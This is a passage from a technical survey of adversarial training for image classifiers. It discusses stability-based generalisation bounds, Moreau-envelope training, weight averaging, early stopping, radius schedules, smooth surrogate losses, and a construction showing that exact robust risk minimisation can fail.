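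The gap can also grow with the radius when kinks have almost no effect. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the εαT bound to several computers that train together and exchange parameters. Its experiment uses logistic regression with 200 features and ten computers, each holding ten examples, with 10% of the labels flipped. The gap in robust loss rises with both ε and T, as predicted. But the attack uses the ℓ2 norm, so the only kink is at w = 0. Training leaves that point almost at once, so something other than kinks must cause most of the increase.

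Competing explanations attribute the difficulty to the data or the model. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classification can require more examples than ordinary classification. Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that a strictly robust classifier may need to be exponentially large in the input dimension, even when the classes are well separated. Either would make a large generalisation gap likely however smooth the loss was, but neither alone explains why test accuracy falls late in training.

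The data distribution affects the robust gap. Wang and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training and test images by up to 8/255 with several poisoning methods, then trained at a radius of 4/255. Some of the methods considerably reduced the robust gap on the altered data, although the training algorithm and radius stayed the same. The earlier stability bounds do not predict this change because they use only worst-case constants.

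Their bound includes the variance of the gradients and the robust risk at the starting point, but in the convex case both appear only in terms divided by n, and the main adversarial term is still LηαT. Their most detailed results cover only a single pass through the data, whereas robust overfitting usually starts after many passes. A separate result allows several passes but depends on the test risk of the final model, which is what we want to predict.

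### Training on the Moreau envelope

If kinks cause part of the gap, an algorithm that smooths the training objective should reduce the gap. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes one based on the Moreau envelope of the robust empirical risk F. It works like the proximal-point method described earlier, using adversarial training steps to reduce F(w) + (p/2)‖w − u‖² for a fixed centre u, but it then moves the centre only part of the way to the resulting w. The update is u ← τu + (1 − τ)w, with τ between 0 and 1, and the final model is u.

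Moving the centre is approximately gradient descent on the envelope with step size α = (1 − τ)/p. If p is larger than F's weak convexity constant, the envelope has the same global minimisers as F, so the method changes only the algorithm, not the objective.

For a convex loss, the stability proof has two parts. Replacing one training example moves the exact minimiser for a fixed centre by at most 2L/(np), because the quadratic term makes the problem strongly convex. Gradient steps on the envelope do not push two centres apart, because the envelope is smooth. Together these facts limit the growth in the distance between centres to 2Lα/n per update. If the training steps leave the parameters at distance e from the exact minimiser, the gap satisfies

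gap ≤ L(2L/n + 2pe) Σα

where the sum is over the updates of the centre. The radius has disappeared from the bound, but the error e has taken its place. To recover the order αT/n, e has to be at most about 1/(pn). For weakly convex losses, the paper proves a bound of order T^q/n under a similar accuracy condition and with shrinking steps.

Solving the inner problem accurately enough for the paper's analysis takes on the order of n² steps, which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10 if we ignore constants. For practical use, the paper suggests one epoch per centre, or at most 50,000 steps. The method then takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training, but the proof no longer guarantees that the adversary's contribution is gone.

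In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, robust test accuracy stopped declining late in training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a larger CIFAR-10 network, with and without extra images labelled by another model.

| Training method | Standard robust loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| Moreau envelope | 51.66% | 55.23% |
| SGD, extra images | 58.41% | 59.45% |
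| Moreau envelope, extra images | 59.14% | 62.76% |

The new algorithm adds 0.7 to 0.9 points with the standard robust loss and 3.3 points with TRADES. The extra images add about 7.5 points in every comparison. Xiao and colleagues interpret the two gains as separate reductions in the terms with ε and 1/n. The gains add up almost exactly, but they would also do so if the algorithm helped for a reason unrelated to kinks. The baseline without the envelope comes from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

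The 2024 paper also tests the absolute-value loss ‖w − z‖₁ on ten-dimensional Gaussian data, without an adversary. It reports that as the sample grows to 100,000, the gap approaches zero under the new method but not under SGD. The SGD result is surprising because, with only ten parameters in a bounded region, the training and test risks must converge for any algorithm. The measured gap may include optimisation error.

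### Weight averaging

Weight averaging changes only the algorithm. Training runs as usual, but the final model uses an average of the parameters from different times during training. The Moreau-envelope method reduces to weight averaging when p = 0, because nothing then pulls w towards the centre.

The distance between two averaged models is at most the distance between their training runs, averaged over time. If the bound on the distance between runs grows linearly, averaging halves the bound, as Xiao and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper. Stopping after T/2 steps would also halve it. With the √T growth derived above, averaging would leave two-thirds of the adversary's term.

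In practice, averaging seems to be responsible for most of the benefit of the Moreau-envelope method. Xiao and colleagues varied p in the TRADES version on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 63.17% at p = 0 and between 62.40% and 63.86% for eleven values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, without a clear trend. Varying τ had a much larger effect:

| τ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.86% |
| 0.5 | 58.34% |
| 0.9 | 62.57% |
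| 0.995 | 63.17% |

At τ = 0, the method is the ordinary proximal-point method. The 2024 paper proves that this version is also uniformly stable for convex losses if it solves the inner problems accurately. In the experiments, it performed about as well as SGD and did not prevent robust overfitting, so the stability proof for convex losses does not predict which version works on networks. The paper presents the theory as a possible explanation of why averaging works, but its results give little reason to prefer the full method to plain averaging.

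### Early stopping

Early stopping also leaves the objective unchanged. Longer training reduces the optimisation error but allows a larger gap, so the sum of the two bounds has a minimum. If training starts at distance D from the best parameters, the bound with εαT is smallest at

T = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n))

With D = 10 and the other values from the first table, the best stopping time is about 4,000 steps with an adversary and about 158,000 without one. But if we use the tighter √T bound, the time with an adversary becomes about 69,000 steps, so the formula is too sensitive to the proof technique to guide practice. Xiao and colleagues suggest measuring robust accuracy on a separate validation set during training and keeping the parameters from the epoch where it is highest. This prevents later epochs from doing damage whatever causes the overfitting, so its success is not evidence for the stability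 account.

The 2022 paper applies the same analysis to cyclic learning rates, which rise linearly from zero to a peak and then fall back to zero. With a peak of 2α, the step sizes have the same sum as with a constant rate of α, and the bound on the gap is also the same. The cyclic rate's advantage comes from needing fewer steps.

### Changing the radius during training

A radius schedule makes early training easier by starting with a weaker adversary. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* gives empirical reasons for this. During the first 2,000 updates of a CIFAR-10 network, a larger radius produced smaller gradients, and the parameters stayed closer to where they started. During the last 2,000 updates, a larger radius produced larger gradients, which did not vanish. Large radii can also leave many ReLUs permanently inactive. If every ReLU in one layer of a narrow network becomes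 inactive, the output no longer depends on the input and the earlier layers stop learning.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose periodic adversarial scheduling, which increases the perturbation radius during a warm-up phase and then varies it in cycles. They report higher robust accuracy than with a fixed radius and less sensitivity to the learning rate, without extra computation. Each radius defines a different robust risk, so the schedule changes the objective during training, and the intended risk is minimised only while the radius is at its full value.

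They also find that larger radii lead to sharper minima, meaning minima with higher curvature. Models at sharp minima often perform poorly on new data, but the connection is disputed. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature but leaves every prediction the same. Sharpness alone therefore cannot establish that the schedule works by finding models that generalise better. The schedule may mainly help the optimiser through the difficult early phase.

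### Smooth activations and smooth losses

Replacing ReLUs with smooth units removes the kinks that come from the network itself, but the maximum over perturbations can still create others. Xiao and colleagues suggest the SiLU, which multiplies u by 1/(1 + exp(−u)), to reduce L_z and therefore the adversary's term in the bound. Its slope changes by at most 0.5 per unit of u, with no jump at zero. Changing the units changes the model, and therefore the robust risk as a function of its parameters, but not the loss formula or the perturbation set. L_z also depends on the weights, which may grow during training and offset part of the improvement.

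A smooth surrogate loss changes the objective directly. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) studies a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for multiclass classifiers. It introduces smooth adversarial versions of these losses and proves bounds on the robust error in terms of the surrogate error. Unlike ordinary consistency results, these bounds account for which classifiers the model can represent. In every setting tested, the new losses gave higher accuracy than TRADES, both on unperturbed images and under AutoAttack.

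These results support the new losses, but they do not isolate the effect of smoothness, since the objectives also differ in other ways. A loss that is smooth in the model's scores can still give a non-smooth robust risk, as the logistic loss does with ℓ∞ perturbations. A strong enough squared penalty on the perturbation, discussed earlier, guarantees a smooth robust risk and restores the αT/n bound for convex losses, but it changes the objective.

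### When exact minimisation still fails

Even a perfect optimiser may not produce a robust model. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that for some classes of classifiers with finite VC dimension, exactly minimising the robust empirical risk fails on new data, although another learning method succeeds. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that minimising the training error works once there is enough data.

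A small version of the problem has six inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap. The correct label is always +. Each classifier answers + everywhere except at two isolated points, where it answers −. These points lie in two different balls, but not at their centres. The class contains one such classifier for every pair of balls, and no two classifiers answer − at the same point. The VC dimension is 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two classifiers that answer − at the same point.

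Suppose the data come, with equal probability, from only four of the six inputs. One classifier has both its weak spots in the two unused balls, so its robust error is zero. Two training examples cover at most two of the four inputs. A learner can get zero robust training error by choosing a classifier with no weak spots in the balls around those inputs, but it has no information about which of the other balls are unused. If the two examples are different, four balls remain, two of which are unused. On average, one of the chosen classifier's two weak spots is then in a used ball, so its average robust error is 1/4.

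More data does not solve the problem if the class is rich enough. Suppose there are 3m inputs, of which 2m are in use, and each classifier has m weak spots. Then m training examples still leave an average robust error of at least 1/4. We can combine these constructions for all m into one class by using separate inputs for each m and giving every classifier a weak spot in each ball outside its own group. This class still has VC dimension 1, but no sample size is enough for a learner that must choose a classifier from it.

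A learner can easily succeed here if it may use classifiers outside the class, such as a majority vote of any three classifiers in it. The vote answers + everywhere because no two of the three are wrong at the same point. Montasser and colleagues show that such "improper" learning works for every class with finite VC dimension. As Xiao and colleagues note, the proof uses sample compression, in which a small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct the final classifier. The proof cannot rely on training and test risks agreeing across the whole class, because they don't agree in examples like this one.
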